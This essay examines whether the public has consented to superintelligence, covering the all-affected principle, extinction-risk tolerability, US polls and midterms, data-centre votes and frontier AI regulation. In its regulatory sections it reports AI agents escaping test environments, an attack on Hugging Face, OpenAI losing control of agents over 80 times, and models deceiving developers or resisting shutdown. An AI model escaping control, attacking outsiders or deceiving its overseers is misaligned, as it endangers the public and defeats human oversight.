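Under the all-affected principle, anyone with an interest at stake should have a say. Robert Goodin's unusually broad version includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. He rejects limiting the vote to the people a decision actually affects, because nobody could then draw up the list of voters until they knew what the voters would decide. He accepts that his version would give everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, and that it may be politically impossible.

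*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* contains the common criticism that Goodin's reading of the principle, though the only coherent one, is useless for drawing boundaries between electorates. It would be odd, for example, to let the whole world vote on a Belgian bus timetable. This criticism has less force for superintelligence, where there is no boundary to draw because extinction would affect a farmer in Kenya as much as an engineer in San Francisco.

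The decision whether to build superintelligence is being made mainly in the United States, with China some way behind. Americans eligible to vote make up about 3 per cent of the world's population, so even a perfectly fair American referendum would leave out nearly everyone at risk.

Future generations cannot vote. Goodin thinks democracies therefore have a duty to protect them by law, perhaps through a commissioner who speaks for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies and review their work but cannot overrule them.

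In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö doubts that people in the distant future have any claim to a say. A major political decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have been born without it. The decision therefore cannot have made them worse off. If it led to extinction, no future people would exist to object. Tännsjö still thinks such a decision could be wrong, but not because it ignored the wishes of people who never existed. His argument doesn't apply to today's children, who make up almost 30 per cent of the world's population and have the longest to live with the result.

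One partial solution is for several countries to decide together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends that a coalition of democracies govern the first project to build AGI, partly because that project might turn into a world government. Such a coalition would represent many more people than Congress does, but it would leave out China's 1.4 billion people.

In *Defining the demos*, Ben Saunders suggests limiting what countries may do instead of giving foreigners a vote. The limit would be similar to the one on individuals, who may run their own lives as long as they do not injure others. The United States could then decide for itself how to use AI, but it could not expose Kenyans to serious danger without their agreement. This is more practical than a world referendum, but someone has to decide how much danger is serious.

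### The comparison with tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has put numbers on that question for industrial hazards. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Business Today interprets this as a reference to AI that is misaligned with its makers' aims. GDN Online reports that he considers the risk from existing models low and is worried about more capable ones that improve themselves.

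If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean a yearly risk of

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

or about one in 95. Since Hubinger thinks today's risk is low, he presumably expects less than that now and more later.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a one in 10,000 risk of death per year as the most an activity may impose on a member of the public "in the wider interest of society". HSE normally regards any higher risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it.

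| Chance of extinction over ten years | Equivalent yearly risk | Compared with HSE's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (Hubinger says more) | 1 in 95 | About 105 times the limit |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| 1 in 10 million (a sceptic's guess) | 1 in 100 million | One ten-thousandth of the limit |

HSE calls its figures guidelines and asks people to apply them with common sense. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers often misunderstand such targets. HSE set its limits with factories, railways and power stations in mind, and says they rarely matter in practice because most industries are far safer. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about one in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

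The limit also applies to each person's own risk, regardless of how many people would die together. For a single industrial site, HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate for an accident that would kill everybody is over 50 times that. HSE also asks for stricter precautions where the harm would be irreversible or would fall on future generations. The comparison in the table is therefore more lenient towards AI than HSE's standards would be.

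Hubinger's number is much less reliable than HSE's, because HSE's is based on a count of gas deaths and no such count is possible for extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, a 10 per cent risk can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Hinton has estimated the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Musk has put it as high as 20. Amodei's figure of 25 per cent is for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

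The sceptic in the table is a commenter who replied to Matthew on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI might kill everyone*. He started from the typical mammal species' lifespan of about a million years, judged humans to be much hardier, and reached an estimate a million times lower than Hubinger's. But the fossil record is a poor guide to this danger, because no other mammal has tried to build something cleverer than itself.

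Even if the ten-year risk were 1 per cent, a tenth of Hubinger's figure, it would still be about ten times HSE's limit. To meet that limit, a developer would have to show that the chance of extinction over the decade was less than one in a thousand, and no developer has published evidence that comes close to showing this.

Meeting the limit would not settle whether the public had consented. A British document on nuclear risk, available on the website of the country's nuclear regulator, ONR, distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk to get certain benefits, trusting that someone is controlling it. It also says that the final judgement belongs to the people who have to bear the risk, not to experts alone.

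### Past inventions, vetoes and the cost of waiting

Defenders of AI sometimes point out that no public voted on electricity or the internet, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks every invention needs permission in advance. Electricity spread slowly, its harms were local, and people could correct mistakes along the way. HSE estimates that electricity carries a yearly risk of death of about one in a million and saves many more lives than it takes. Legislatures also got involved early. In 1882, the British Parliament passed a law regulating electricity suppliers and letting local authorities buy them out after 21 years.

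Some publics have voted on a technology. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and 50.5 per cent said no.

The closest precedent for risking everyone's life is the first atomic bomb. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they did not ask the public for consent. But the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told her they would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hubinger's figure is more than 30,000 times that threshold.

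Another reply is that a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid everything, since one person could block a vaccine or a railway. This is true, but it rules out only express consent from each individual, not majority voting, which Locke himself thought people accept when they form a political community. Majorities can still mistreat minorities. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a mostly Catholic town that uses its control over building to stop its Muslims from putting up a mosque. His worry is a good reason not to let majorities decide which chatbots people may use at home. It is a weaker reason to exclude majorities from a decision that could kill them, because a dangerous system would also endanger people who don't use it.

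Delay also costs lives, as Amodei argues from his father's death. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives, while extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people. On a simple count of expected deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

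30 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.36%

or 0.36 percentage points. If a year of safety research cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, waiting would save far more lives than it cost. If the risk were only 0.1 per cent to begin with, waiting would cost more than it saved, even if it removed the risk entirely. A delay that left people no better prepared would save nobody.

This argument is therefore strong for people who think the danger is small, at least if they count only people alive now. It also depends on superintelligence being the only way to get the benefits. Hardin reports that several signatories of the statement would rather build controllable AI tools for medicine and other specific problems. The better those tools are, the less people would lose by delaying superintelligence.

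The remaining reply repeats the race argument that one country's refusal may only leave the decision to another. Austria's refusal did not stop Czechoslovakia from starting a nuclear plant at Temelín, some 60 kilometres from the Austrian border. Refusal by the United States would matter much more, because the leading developers are there, but Chinese companies could continue. This affects whether a refusal would work, but an ineffective refusal is still not consent. A legislature worried about the problem could make its refusal depend on what other countries did.

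### The weakest procedure that would count

Steven Boykey Sidley, who quoted Harris in *Daily Maverick*, wants a public vote but admits he has no idea what the ballot paper would ask. Even defining superintelligence for the ballot would be difficult. Hardin's press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The explanation published with the statement, which TheZvi reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A developer might meet the first definition well before the second.

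A country could reasonably count as consenting to superintelligence only if its elected legislature voted specifically on whether to allow it, using a definition that an independent body could test. Before the vote, legislators and the public would need a report on the risks, written by people the developers did not choose. The developers would have to obey a "no". A "yes" would have to expire after a year or two unless the legislature renewed it, and would have to cover only systems that people could still shut down, so that voters could later reverse the decision.

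Opinion polls and company consultations fall short of public consent because nobody has to act on the results. A general election falls short because voters are choosing on many issues at once. There are good arguments for requiring more than the minimum. Goodin thinks that changes as large as amending a constitution call for more than a simple majority. Ireland asked 99 citizens, most chosen at random, to study its abortion law before the country voted on it in 2018, and a similar assembly could study AI.

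Even a unanimous Congress could consent only for Americans. For everyone else, the minimum would be an agreement between their governments and the country where the training takes place. Without one, that country should at least keep the danger below a limit like HSE's, although this would protect foreigners without giving them a say.

Refusal should require less agreement than consent, because a legislature can reverse a refusal a year later but may be unable to reverse consent. An ordinary majority would be enough to refuse, as would a failure to renew an earlier permission. But waiting is also irreversible for people who die of diseases that AI might have cured, so the legislature should have to reconsider the question on a fixed date. The refusal also has to stop the work, as it did in Austria, where parliament banned nuclear power the month after the 1978 referendum and the plant at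 Zwentendorf never opened.

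## What publics have said and done so far

No country has voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence. Pollsters have asked people about it, mostly in the United States, where AI was a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Dozens of American towns voted on data centres on the same day. A few organisations have consulted the public on how chatbots should behave.

### Polls on superintelligence

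The most detailed poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), appeared alongside the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read a definition of "superhuman AI": systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

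The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop such AI. Another 34 per cent would allow it only after developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Sixteen per cent wanted companies to develop it either through normal business processes or as fast as possible, with only 5 per cent choosing the latter.

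The institute campaigns for a ban, which is a reason for caution, but the description was reasonably balanced. Respondents also liked many of the promised benefits, and 67 per cent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI. Sixty-five per cent considered concentration of power a good reason not to build it, and 66 per cent said the same of extinction. When respondents chose who should decide whether and how to develop the technology, the companies came fourth, behind two kinds of scientific organisation and national regulators.

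People who scored well on a quiz about AI's current abilities were more cautious. Seventy-two per cent of them chose "never" or "only once safe", compared with 49 per cent of those who scored badly. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so it may have measured worry as well as knowledge. Fifty-two per cent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development.

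Opposition was still widespread a year later. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

### How the wording changes the answer

Support for a pause depends heavily on what other options people are given. The table compares five American polls. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers the poll for Fox News. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams) covers the poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and *Poll* (The Blaze, 2026) covers the survey Public First ran for Politico. The figures from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also appear in El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

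| Pollster | Sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator exists and to ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
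| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | 64% support |
| Public First | 2,064 adults, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University | Adults, September 2026 | Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the present pace, or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% faster |

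The gap between 68 and 48 per cent is more likely to come from the wording of the questions than from the news, although the samples also differed. Data for Progress described a bill that would set up a regulator and then let work on advanced AI resume, which sounds less drastic than a plain pause. News does not explain the gap. Data for Progress published its result the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, so it finished polling before his warning had spread widely. Public First polled the following week, when newspapers were carrying many such warnings, and found less support for a pause.

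The Quinnipiac result shows how much a middle option can affect measured support for stopping. Without "slow down" on the list, the 47 per cent who chose it would have had to pick something else. Support for stopping could have been anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of them had switched to it, to 77 per cent, if all had. Both 48 and 68 per cent fall inside that range, so a campaigner on either side could quote an honest poll and still mislead people.

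Questions about extinction vary in the same way. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI in an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. Someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger and still think it unlikely.

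Support for compulsory safety standards is steadier. Quinnipiac's respondents backed independent standards by 86 per cent to 9, even if that meant slower development. In June the AI Policy Institute, which argues for regulation, offered voters several policies in different combinations. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative.

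Americans also want to keep up with China, which would be hard if the United States alone halted development. In a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too or if the American lead were large enough to give up some of it.

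### Trust in the companies

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 per cent had no trust in them at all, 29 per cent had "not so much", and 3 per cent had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier, but that question also covered businesses such as shops and banks that use AI but don't develop it.

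The critics' charge about power has wide support. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) asked, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" and listed four aims. Seventy-eight per cent said yes to "Give themselves more power", but 71 per cent also said yes to scientific and medical advances, so most people evidently believe the companies have mixed motives. CBS did not specify how much power, so someone who thinks OpenAI wants to dominate its market could have answered yes without imagining a coup.

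In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether the organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Five per cent said they did and 47 per cent said they did not, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

Distrust has not stopped people from using AI products. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of American adults use chatbots, although majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll for ABC News, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 50 per cent called it good for them personally. Someone can sensibly hold both views, because a technology can be useful to a person and still harm society.

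### Other countries

In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty per cent favoured outlawing AI "smarter than human", and 9 per cent trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. These results are close to the American ones, but a campaign group paid for this poll too.

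The largest international surveys cover only AI in general. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about AI's growing use in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The figure was 50 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in South Korea. The American figure had risen from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by June 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

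A study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, also from 2025, covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. People in countries such as Nigeria and India may therefore not share American views on superintelligence. They might be more in favour of it, or they might like useful software but still object to a few people in California putting their lives at risk.

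### The midterms of November 2026

By 1 December the Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they will hold the Senate 56 to 44. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent said "crucial" and 33 per cent said "major". The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters. The question also put AI and data centres together, so the answers don't separate voters angry about their electricity bills from those afraid of human extinction.

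Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. This fits the article's argument that the issue helped the Democrats, but some people may have turned against data centres because their preferred candidates had. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre near them, but still voted mainly for Republicans.

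A few winners had taken positions on superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban it. But he was also outspoken about data centres, and it's unclear from his victory which of his policies people were voting for.

### The votes on data centres

Reports of the local votes on data centers give different totals. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written after officials had counted every measure, has the best count. It reports that voters in ten states considered 41 measures on 3 November and chose new limits or requirements in 40. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* listed 45 measures the morning after, before some places had reported. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the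 midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 successful restrictions. According to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026), the election website Ballotpedia found at least 50 measures in all of 2026, and the results favoured limits in 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November.

Voters have generally backed limits on data centres, often by huge margins. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent voted to ban data centres over 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that at least six places banned data centres outright. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town with fewer than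 a thousand residents, where voters declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

A vote against a data centre may be about electricity bills or noise rather than superintelligence. In the August survey, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned environmental damage when they explained their opposition, 15 per cent mentioned the quality of life nearby, and 10 per cent mentioned utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. These answers suggest that a minority voted against a data centre because it was the only part of the AI industry on their ballot, though some surely did.

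The measures will also do little to slow AI research, because Ohio projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead and companies can build new ones in other towns. The National Law Review article adds that limits on new construction make existing data centres more valuable. A policy that voters adopted partly out of anger at big technology companies could therefore strengthen the companies that built early.

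### What the industry spent

Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates friendly to AI, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). He has many political interests besides AI, so only an unknown part of that money counts as spending by the AI industry. According to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026), OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen had put in tens of millions of dollars by March to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards.

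The best-known contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The seat was open because Jerrold Nadler was retiring, and it is so safely Democratic that the primary effectively decides who holds it. About 90,000 people voted in the district's Democratic primary in 2022. If turnout had been the same, the $29 million that Gautam Mukunda says AI billionaires spent on the race would have come to

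$29 million ÷ 90,000 ≈ $320 per voter

or roughly ten times what a winning candidate for the House usually spends on a whole campaign.

The spending did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat. It may still have changed the margin, or even the winner, since other candidates could also have supported regulation. Nobody can know how the primary would have gone without the advertisements. If the spending frightened politicians elsewhere, as Mukunda fears, they would have held back bills they might otherwise have introduced, and those are hard to count.

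Industry spending seems to have had little effect on the local votes. Companies and their allies outspent opponents by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group with a stake in the issue, but the industry lost nearly every vote. Spending probably helps more when voters know little about the candidates than when they are deciding on a noisy building near their homes.

### Asking people more carefully

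Citizens' assemblies give randomly chosen people time to hear evidence and argue before they decide, whereas polls mostly record first reactions. In early 2024 the Belgian government invited 60 randomly selected people to spend three weekends discussing AI's role in the European Union. They produced nonbinding recommendations for politicians.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran a forum for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem. More participants thought AI had a positive effect after the forum than before it. An informed public would therefore not necessarily become more hostile to AI. However, the sponsor chose a topic that assumed chatbots would exist, and a discussion of extinction might have made participants' views more negative.

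Anthropic went further that year by training a model on principles drawn from a public consultation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions on Polis, a website for finding agreement between groups with different opinions. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with those it already used for Claude. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility than Anthropic's did.

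Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each set of principles. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. The exercise had a small lasting effect on the product. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disabled people to Claude's constitution, which it credited to the exercise.

The Americans who took part influenced one sentence in a long document, which is more influence than most customers of a technology company have. But Anthropic, Meta and the Belgian government did not ask whether anyone should build superintelligence.

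### Opinion, mandate or refusal

Americans have so far expressed only an opinion on superintelligence itself. In polls, they fairly consistently favour binding safety standards and slower progress, and few want companies to carry on as they are. A much smaller group, about 30 per cent in the best polls, wants to stop powerful AI until someone has checked its safety, or never to build superhuman AI at all. These polls are good evidence that the American public has not consented to superintelligence, but weaker evidence that it has refused, because many who object today would accept it if they believed it was safe.

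Many voters in the midterms cared about AI and few wanted less regulation, which gave the new Congress a loose mandate to regulate it. A senator who votes to ban superintelligence can fairly say that polls support her, but not that voters elected her to do it. The only binding refusals were local, and they applied to buildings rather than to AI development itself.

Pollsters would get better evidence by asking the same question, in the same words, every year and in many countries. They could also ask Americans whether they would still want a pause if China continued, or if a pause delayed a cure for cancer by five years. The largest gap is outside the United States and Europe. Most of the world's people live there, but pollsters have asked them about AI at work or in daily life far more often than about superintelligence. China matters most, because its companies could continue developing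 AI if American ones stopped, but a poll there would be hard to interpret if people were afraid to contradict their government.

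## Laws and regulators that bind frontier developers now

The local votes of November 2026 restrict data centre builders, while AI developers are subject to a European statute, a few American state laws, and older laws against misleading customers or endangering the public. Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models. Bills that would let a federal official suspend a model, or let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, have not become law, according to Crowell & Moring.

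### What the statutes require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each developer must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce any risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

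California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on each new model they release, and give the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must not mislead the public about these risks. An incident is catastrophic under the law if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

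Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the July attack on Hugging Face probably did not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025, which set fines of up to $30 million and forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the highest fine to $3 million.

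Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits from 2028, which California and New York do not require. An audit could reveal that a company was ignoring its own safety plan. Two newer California measures began as plans for other outside checks. SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Better auditors would make the other laws easier to enforce, but registering auditors does not oblige a developer to hire one.

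The table lists the penalties and powers in the main laws, along with the older state laws that California is now using against OpenAI.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation; for the strongest models, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market |
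| SB 53 (California) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety plan, model reports, incident reports | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
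| Unfair competition and public nuisance law (California) | Any business | No unfair or misleading practices, and no danger to the public | Attorney general and some others | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment of gains | Yes, if a judge orders it |

### What Brussels can stop

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a journalist asked whether the Act was any use against agents like OpenAI's. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

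Customers normally use closed models over the internet, so a recall would mean blocking European users. The model would stay on the company's computers in the United States, where its staff could keep using and improving it. Losing European customers would be expensive for the company, but it would not take a powerful model away from a leader who wanted it for himself.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that it does not apply to models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. The companies may challenge this reading in court. Even a win for the Commission would not establish its authority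 over models that stay inside the company and do what its leader wants.

So far the Commission has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of questions concerned safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

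Mondaq describes the AI Office's requests for information as legally binding, but the office titled them "Simple request for information". For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act allows fines for failing to comply as well as for false answers, so refusing would have been risky. For some other AI products, a company may decline a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer.

After OpenAI and Anthropic answered earlier questions, the AI Office asked them on 6 November how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always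 know what their agents were doing, which would limit the usefulness of a duty to report incidents.

Virkkunen has also said that companies should not put systems they consider very dangerous on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is sensible advice about products, but it does not address the July attack, which came from models that OpenAI was testing.

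### Fines and company revenue

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. On that figure, the largest EU fine would be

3% × $70 billion = $2.1 billion

or about eleven days' revenue. The $70 billion is a press report from unnamed sources, and it extrapolates from recent sales instead of adding up a full year's. OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion implies a rate of only $40 billion a year, which would reduce the fine to $1.2 billion. The Act also bases the fine on the previous financial year, so a company growing this fast would pay a smaller share of its current revenue.

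New York's highest fine is

$3 million ÷ $70 billion ≈ 0.004%

of the same revenue, or about 23 minutes' worth. A first violation in New York, or any violation of SB 53, would cost at most eight minutes' revenue. A company could commit several violations, but it would need 700 of them at $3 million each to match the EU fine. Fines this small cannot deter a developer by themselves, although the publicity might.

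The EU's power to restrict a model is a more serious threat to developers than its power to fine them, because they can afford even the EU fine. Anthropic's largest possible fine would be about $2 billion if it kept up its third-quarter revenue for a full year. By comparison, it has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

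### American inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and demands records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to question top executives, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

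The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if they tell agents to practise hacking and the agents attack somebody (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). But Ferguson belongs to a White House task force whose main aim seems to be American leadership in AI, so he may be reluctant to slow the industry. In a first case over deceptive conduct, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can impose fines only if the company breaks that order.

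Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January 2027, and with it the committee chairmanships, which normally carry the power to issue subpoenas. The incoming Democratic majorities plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that they will issue many subpoenas.

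Australia's parliament has also held a hearing. Legislators can make executives explain themselves in public, and lying to them may be a crime, but a committee cannot fine a company for building an unsafe model or order it to stop. The committee has to persuade the rest of the legislature to pass a law.

### California's case against OpenAI

In the most important new case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September and sued it on 16 November. He accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His claims rest on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53 alone or on charity law, although the OpenAI Foundation is a defendant.

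California Attorney General Bonta's main new evidence is OpenAI's admission to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by sending mostly public information and redacted messages. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, OpenAI responds that it has published detailed reports and cooperated with Bonta, and that he has singled it out over a problem every major developer has found.

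The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But a court might count every misleading statement that reached the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson by counting its misleading marketing materials about surgical mesh one by one. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

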